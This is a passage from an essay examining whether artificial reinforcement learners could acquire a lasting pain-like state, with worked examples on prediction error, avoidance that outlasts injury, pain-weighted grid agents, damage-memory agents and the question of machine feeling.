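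Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It could explain why a little reassurance often has no effect, why some patients recover suddenly, and why one careless remark about a worn spine might undo months of progress. The simple learning rule doesn't predict such sudden changes, which researchers could look for in patients' daily ratings during treatment.

The rest of the model mostly restates what Valenzuela assumes. Alarming messages make a symptom seem threatening because she gave them a negative sign. Unlearning means assigning new values to E, H and a. No equation describes how experience would change these values, so strictly speaking the model doesn't include learning. Nobody has measured these quantities in patients. Valenzuela presents the model as an illustration and a way to help doctors and patients talk about pain.

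Even the jumps Valenzuela describes depend on whether a patient can stay in the shallower valley, which she leaves unclear. Hysteresis requires this, but she also says that automatic attention usually settles in the deepest valley. If it always did, the patient would cross over at the same level of reassurance in both directions, and a single alarming remark would be no more powerful than a reassuring one of the same size.

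## Could an artificial reinforcement learner acquire such a state?

Unlike Valenzuela's model of patients, an artificial reinforcement learner has a rule for how experience changes its state, and a programmer can read every number the rule changes. If persistent pain can be learned, it should be possible to write a learner that starts without it, is injured, and still has it after the injury has healed. To test whether a learner has done this, we first have to decide which of its numbers would count as pain.

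### Which number would be the pain?

The candidates are reward, prediction error, value and belief. To see how they come apart, suppose a learner sits in a single state and receives a reward of −1 at every step. Most learners also count future rewards, but give them less weight the further away they are. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. The value of the state therefore settles at −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, which adds up to −10. The prediction error now has to include the future as well:

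prediction error = reward + 0.9 × value of next state − value of present state

Once the value has settled at −10, the prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 0. The punishment continues, but the learner now predicts it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error starts at −1 and shrinks by 5 per cent a step, so about a tenth remains after 45 steps.

Lasting pain cannot be prediction error alone. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* calls prediction error the central teaching signal in reinforcement learning models of pain, and such a signal should fade once there is nothing left to learn. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defined a learner's happiness as its prediction error. They proved that a learner that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, and compared this to lottery winners and accident victims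 who return to their usual level of happiness. Chronic pain does not fit this pattern well. In Apkarian's laboratory, patients whose pain persisted still rated it at 54 out of 100 after a year, when it was unlikely to surprise them.

Daswani and Leike also tested their definition on data from a smartphone gambling game with 18,420 players. The happiness values it produced had an average correlation of 0.56 with players' reported happiness, but a simple total of the rewards did just as well, at 0.59. They describe one case in which negative errors can last. A learner that knows the best action in every state, but sometimes acts at random, will on average receive less reward than its value estimates predict. That shortfall comes from the learner's own mistakes and would end if it always took the best action.

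Reward is a more natural candidate because it stays at −1 for as long as the punishment does, but a standard learner does not learn its reward. Mahajan and colleagues point out that the environment supplies it, like points in a video game, whereas an animal has to work out from its own observations how good or bad things are. If a standard learner keeps receiving −1, the environment is still supplying it, much as a worn joint keeps sending signals.

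The zero point is also arbitrary, so a minus sign is not enough to make a reward painful. Daswani and Leike note that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the problem essentially unchanged. A learner that chooses between −1 and −2 faces the same decision as one that chooses between 9 and 8. The constant does matter if the learner can end the task early, because negative rewards at each step then favor finishing sooner.

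Value can last too, but it combines how bad things are with how long they will continue. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of −1 at every step forever has the same value as a single immediate reward of −10. Low value therefore seems more like dread than pain. A belief that the body is injured can also last, as in the models of Eckert and Mahajan, but a mechanic can be certain that a car is damaged without feeling pain. For a belief to be painful, it would at least have to affect the learner's reward.

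The difference between the candidates is clearest when the punishment stops:

| Quantity | While the punishment lasts | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | 0 immediately |
| Prediction error | −1 at first, then fades to 0 | +1 at first, then fades to 0 |
| Value | Settles at −10 | Climbs back to −1 in about 45 steps |
| Belief in an injury | This learner has none | Can stay high if evidence is missing |

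The +1 resembles relief. This learner recovers completely because it has no way of avoiding the state in which things have improved.

### Avoidance that outlasts the injury

A learner that can choose its actions may not recover. Suppose it can either move or rest at each step. Resting always pays 0. Moving pays −10 while the learner is injured and +1 once it has healed. To keep things simple, the learner cares only about the immediate payoff, its learning rate is 0.5, and it values moving at 0 to begin with. It has to move twice while injured:

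First move: 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5

Second move: −5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 5) = −7.5

Then the injury heals, and moving now gives a reward of +1. A learner that always takes the highest-valued action still values moving at −7.5 and resting at 0, so it rests. Resting doesn't change its estimate for moving, so it keeps resting and never learns that the reward has changed.

If the learner instead moves at random on 5 per cent of steps, the value of moving rises to −3.25 after the first try, then to −1.13, −0.06 and +0.47. After the fourth try, at about 80 steps, moving has a higher value than resting, and the learner chooses to move from then on.

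The length of the injury has almost no effect on how many tries the learner needs to recover. After a hundred painful moves the value of moving would be close to −10, and the learner would still need only four tries. In the predictive theories, by contrast, a patient's expectation becomes harder to shift with every painful day. The learner's recovery depends on how often it tries moving. Designers often reduce random moves as a learner improves, so an injury late in training could leave permanent avoidance where an early one would not. But keeping the random moves means more painful moves during an injury, about 50 in 1,000 steps at a rate of 5 per cent.

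Denrell and March described this asymmetry in 2001 and called it the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. A learner discovers that it has overestimated an option because it keeps choosing it, but it doesn't correct an underestimate if it avoids the option.

A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, yet the learner's final estimate averages −0.14 and is negative 59 per cent of the time. The learner weights every payoff equally, but a bad start affects the final estimate more than a good one because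 fewer samples follow it.

This partly addresses one difficulty for the information restriction theory, that people who avoid lifting still have to get out of bed. Moving less could leave them somewhat too pessimistic even if they never stop moving. But the bias is small, and Denrell shows that it disappears as samples accumulate, as they would over five years of getting out of bed every morning.

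The resting learner has acquired lasting avoidance, but not lasting pain on any of the four measures. It receives 0, expects 0, makes no errors and has no belief about its body. The −7.5 is for an action it never takes. Similarly, avoidance in patients could explain a fear of bending but not back pain while sitting.

### Agents with chronic pain built in

Petrowski and Gašić came closer to modelling pain at rest by building Eckert's normal and chronic observers into reinforcement learners. Their agents live on a seven-by-seven grid and can move in four directions or stay where they are. One square has food and gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. All other squares give 0. In one version, the agent lives for 2,500 steps and the food stays in one place. In the other, the agent lives for 5,000 steps and the food moves to a different corner every 1,250.

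The agents do not learn from the food reward directly. They learn from a quantity that Petrowski and Gašić call well-being:

well-being = happiness − w₄ × belief in pain

happiness = w₁ × food reward + w₂ × expectation term + w₃ × comparison term

The expectation term measures an outcome against what the agent expected, and the comparison term measures it against a fixed standard, the aspiration level. Both terms come from *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022), which reports that agents with such a reward were less happy but learned faster. The observer inside the agent receives a noxious signal whenever happiness falls below zero and a harmless one otherwise. "Noxious" therefore means something like "disappointing", and nothing in the grid can damage the agent.

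For each version, Petrowski and Gašić tried 312,130 different reward functions, ran each of them 300 times, and reported the best agent in each category. These are the average numbers of steps on the food, out of 5,000, when the food moved:

| What happiness includes | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food reward only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expectation only | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
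| Comparison only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| Food reward and expectation | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Food reward and comparison | 4,009 | 4,166 | 4,205 |
| Expectation and comparison | 4,194 | 4,223 | 4,235 |
| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

The chronic agents did best in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. When the food stayed in one place, normal and chronic pain still helped, but about equally. With food reward only, for example, agents scored 1,859 without pain, 2,280 with normal pain and 2,266 with chronic pain.

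In the "food reward and expectation" row, the best chronic agent's well-being rose to about zero while it was on the food and fell below zero whenever it left, so its cumulative well-being stayed negative throughout its lifetime. The corresponding normal agent found less food, but its cumulative well-being was mostly positive. Petrowski and Gašić compare the chronic agent to someone who takes a drug for relief from a permanently low mood, and its good performance to that of people who keep functioning despite chronic pain. They acknowledge that their models do not represent actual clinical pain.

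Chronic pain did not help agents in general. The worst agents in the same category also had chronic pain, so the results show only that it can help when someone has searched for the right weights.

These agents did not acquire their pain, because each one had either the normal or the chronic observer for life. The chronic observer's belief in pain stays at 0.78, so its pain term only deducts the same amount from the agent's reward at every step. Petrowski and Gašić more or less accept this when they say that the chronic model approximates a constant decrement.

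### Pain or optimism?

A constant deduction can help a learner even though it changes the payoff of every action equally. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains why. If every action starts with a value of 0, and every action the agent tries pays less than 0, then the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. Deducting a constant therefore has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and starting with optimistic values. In the paper's maze experiment, a simple learner reached its goal sooner with a deduction than with a standard method of encouraging exploration. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives the same explanation of deductions for a learner that adjusts the settings of another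 algorithm, a task unrelated to pain.

The agents' optimism can be calculated from the published settings, assuming that their values started at zero, which Petrowski and Gašić do not state. A deduction is equivalent to raising every starting value by the deduction divided by (1 − discount). The discount was 0.99, so the equivalent increase is 100 times the deduction.

In the "food reward only" row, the best chronic agent had a w₁ of 0.7 and a w₄ of 0.9. Its deduction was 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7, the same as what the food was worth to it. Dividing this deduction by 0.01 gives 70, which is also the value of staying on the food forever. The agent with "chronic pain" therefore makes the same choices as a pain-free agent that initially values every square as highly as the food.

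In that row, the food reward is never negative, so the normal agent's happiness never falls below zero and its observer never receives a noxious signal. With only harmless signals, the observer's belief settles at about 0.05, so the agent's pain is also constant, and small. Even so, this agent found food nearly twice as often as the agent without pain. The ability to infer its own state can't explain the advantage, because there was nothing to infer.

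By the same calculation, the normal agent started out about half as optimistic as it could reasonably be, with initial values of 5.4 when staying on the food for ever was worth 10. The agent with no optimism scored 1,587, the one with about half scored 3,102, and the one with full optimism scored 4,143. The search had also given the normal agent the largest pain weight and the smallest food weight available, which suggests that a bigger deduction than the settings allowed might have worked better. The three agents also differed in other ways, such as their learning rates, so these results don't prove that optimism caused the difference in scores.

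The "comparison only" row supports the same conclusion, because comparing a reward with a fixed standard is already a form of deduction. The best agent without pain in that row had a standard of 1, so it got 0 on the food and less than 0 everywhere else, just like the chronic agent. It scored 4,171, and adding chronic pain did not significantly improve the score.

Optimistic starting values therefore look like the best explanation for the chronic agent's success. Rerunning the pain-free agents with higher starting values would test this. If they then did as well as the chronic agent, the original experiment would have shown that exploration helps on a grid where food moves, but very little about pain.

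### Machines that remember damage

Petrowski and Gašić's agents have pain without injury, but *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) describes agents with injury and memory. The main one is a simulated floor layer whose knee wears out with use. It chooses among eight kinds of working day, and the best-paid kind wears the knee. It can't observe the wear, but it receives a signal that rises with the load on the worn joint. It tries to get the most work done while keeping the signal below a ceiling. Its parameters stay fixed during its life, so only its memory of how much each activity hurt can change.

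Maass compared three types of worker, using the same 2,000 knees for each. A worker that felt nothing could keep the job until age 55.2. One that felt the load but remembered only its latest work lasted until 56.2, and one that remembered everything lasted until 59.6 and produced the most. The worker without a lasting memory switched to gentler work, stopped feeling the load, and returned to heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a career, while the one that remembered everything never returned to heavy work.

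Memory also protected a simulated fleet of machines, each of which had one kind of work it could not tolerate. Maass trained their controllers with reinforcement learning. The fleet lost 15 per cent of its machines when they could sense and remember incidents, 55 per cent when they could not sense them and 53 per cent when they could not remember them. In a care robot that lifts patients, the signal alone lengthened service life from about 4 years to about 27, but adding memory shortened it by 34 months. This robot already had information on which activities loaded its joints, so memory added nothing useful.

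These agents acquire a memory during their lives that stays after the signal has gone. In the floor layer, though, that memory is correct, because Maass made the wear irreversible. If the knee could heal, the same memory would become a hot-stove problem. There are hints of this in the paper. Maass proves that an agent that overweights its felt pain will overprotect itself, giving up good work without preventing enough damage to make up for it. When a work rule limited kneeling for everyone, the workers that felt and remembered pain had careers about a year shorter on average than those that felt none. But the memory stores a penalty for each activity, and the signal comes only from working, so a resting floor layer feels no pain.

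A robot would also need a way to tell that its body is damaged. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, treats an injury in an animal and a fault in a robot as the same kind of problem, since both have to be inferred. Mahajan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires*, gave a simulated robot arm a simple version of this ability. A neural network was trained on demonstrations of two pick-and-place movements to predict the sensory feedback from each, and its predictions failed when a joint locked. At a false alarm rate of 1 to 5 per cent, the network detected 82 to 83 per cent of 980 simulated faults, only slightly more than a simpler method. It identified the correct joint in 79.5 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for the simpler method.

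The network learned from demonstrations rather than from reward, and it stopped learning before the faults began. If it had kept learning while a joint was locked, it might have come to treat the locked joint as normal, and repairing the arm would then have set off the alarm. Learning would have produced a false signal of damage in a healthy body, which is perhaps the closest thing to learned pain that this kind of machine could have. The error would correct itself if the network kept learning after the repair.

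### What acquisition would take

None of these agents acquires a state that is bad at rest and outlasts the injury. A small extension of the learner that moves or rests shows what is missing. Suppose the learner cannot observe whether it is still injured, so it keeps a belief b, the probability that it is injured. At every step it deducts 5 × b from its own reward, whether it moves or not. Moving still gives a reward of −10 if it is injured and +1 if it has healed. Only moving reveals whether it has healed. The discount factor is 0.9.

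During the injury, signals from the body raise b to 0.9. When the injury heals, the signals stop, but the learner does not treat their absence as evidence of healing, so b stays at 0.9. While the learner rests, its reward is −4.5 at every step, the value of its situation is −45, and its prediction error is 0. It is in a bad state that it was not in before the injury, although nothing is wrong with its body.

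A learner that plans ahead has no reason to move once just to get rid of the deduction. It sees a 10 per cent chance of finding that it has healed, which would reduce the deduction to 0, and a 90 per cent chance of finding that it is injured, which would raise it to 5. The average deduction after the move is therefore 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the same as before. Denrell relies on the same general fact, that a rational learner cannot expect new evidence to shift its belief in a particular direction, because it would already have taken that shift into account.

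The learner gains only the chance to start moving again from a test. The test has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9, while the later moves are worth 0.9 on average, so the learner stays where it is. With these numbers, it would test only if it assigned a probability above 50 per cent to having healed. It would behave differently if uncertainty itself were painful. If a 0.9 probability of still being injured brought a deduction of 4.8 instead of 4.5, finding out whether it had healed would reduce the pain on average. The learner would also recover if its model included injuries healing with time, since its estimated probability of still being injured would eventually drop below 50 per cent without any evidence.

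The example needs a hidden bodily state, a belief that affects reward, and evidence that the learner must give up reward to get. But a programmer still wrote the rule that turns belief into reward, as in Petrowski and Gašić's agents. To acquire the whole state, the learner would have to learn that reward signal too. Maass cites precedents in work on robots with artificial pain and in work by Lipton and colleagues on "intrinsic fear", which penalises an agent for entering situations that tend to come before a catastrophe. A fear signal learned from a few disasters could easily remain too strong, because the agent would avoid the situations that might correct it. To become pain at rest, the signal would have to spread from dangerous situations to harmless ones.

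The learner would also have to learn how to form beliefs about its body. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, could do this with enough experience. An animal could die gathering that experience, but software can go through many simulated injuries before it controls a real robot.

Finally, something has to keep changing after the injury. Memory was enough for Maass's floor layer, which never updated its parameters, although such updates are usually thought necessary. A system with fixed parameters could therefore acquire a lasting state of this kind, as long as it carried forward a memory of its own history.

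Researchers could train agents over many simulated lives in which injuries heal after varying times, then increase the penalty for testing an injury for half of them. If the theory of information restriction is right, more agents in that half should go on penalising themselves at rest after they have healed. Clear evidence of healing, available without penalty, should end the state. Comparison with a further group, given a fixed deduction from reward equal to the average self-imposed penalty, would show how much of any change in behaviour was due only to optimism.

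### Would anything be felt?

IASP defines pain as an experience, so a machine could have all the right internal values and still not be in pain if it has no subjective experience.

Some theories give reasons to think such a state could be felt. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) argues that emotions are manifestations of the kind of prediction-error processing described above. Emotions and prediction errors both evaluate how a situation has changed, alter later behaviour and serve an agent's long-term survival. On this view, quite simple learners might already have something like emotions. The theory has trouble explaining lasting pain, because the learner in constant punishment has an error of zero. However, it allows remembered and imagined events to produce errors, so an agent that kept imagining its future might keep producing them.

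Functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by what it does, regardless of what it is made of, offers a broader argument. Pain warns of damage, seizes attention, interrupts other activities and teaches avoidance. If a machine had a state that did all of this, a functionalist would say it was in pain. A functionalist need not say the same of the agents on the grid, because nothing in them works as attention. Each consists of 245 learned values (one for each of five actions on 49 squares), a belief and a few fixed settings.

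One objection is that a similar function does not guarantee a similar feeling. People correct small errors when they reach for a cup without feeling anything. The brain therefore seems able to learn from errors without experiencing them, and a machine might do all of its learning that way. Others hold that feelings depend on a living body that has to keep itself going. Maass's care robot can at least wear out, but Maass states that "nothing affective is implemented". That statement describes only what the designer intended. No designer can be sure of having left feeling out, because nobody knows what it would take to implement it.

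The chronic agent's negative well-being is poor evidence for or against its suffering. If its values started at zero, it has an optimistic twin, whose values start above zero, that makes the same choice at every step and never receives a negative reward. If negative rewards hurt, one agent suffers all its life and the other doesn't, although they differ only in where zero lies on the scale. A functionalist would find that hard to accept, because the two agents function identically. More plausibly, the sign of a reward does not settle whether an agent suffers, and anyone who thinks the chronic agent does needs another reason.

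Asking the machine doesn't help much either. In 2015, Daswani and Leike remarked that people can tell us how happy they are, but artificial learners could not yet speak. Some systems trained with reinforcement learning now can, but they learned to speak from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, so they could describe pain fluently whether or not they felt anything. Daswani and Leike set consciousness aside as a separate problem, but noted that solving it might tell us which agents' happiness we should care about.

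In the meantime, a designer worried about the chronic agent could replace it with its twin, whose raised starting values produce the same behaviour as the constant deduction. The learner that deducts 5 × b has no such twin, because its deduction rises and falls with its belief about its body, and no change to its starting values would reproduce that.
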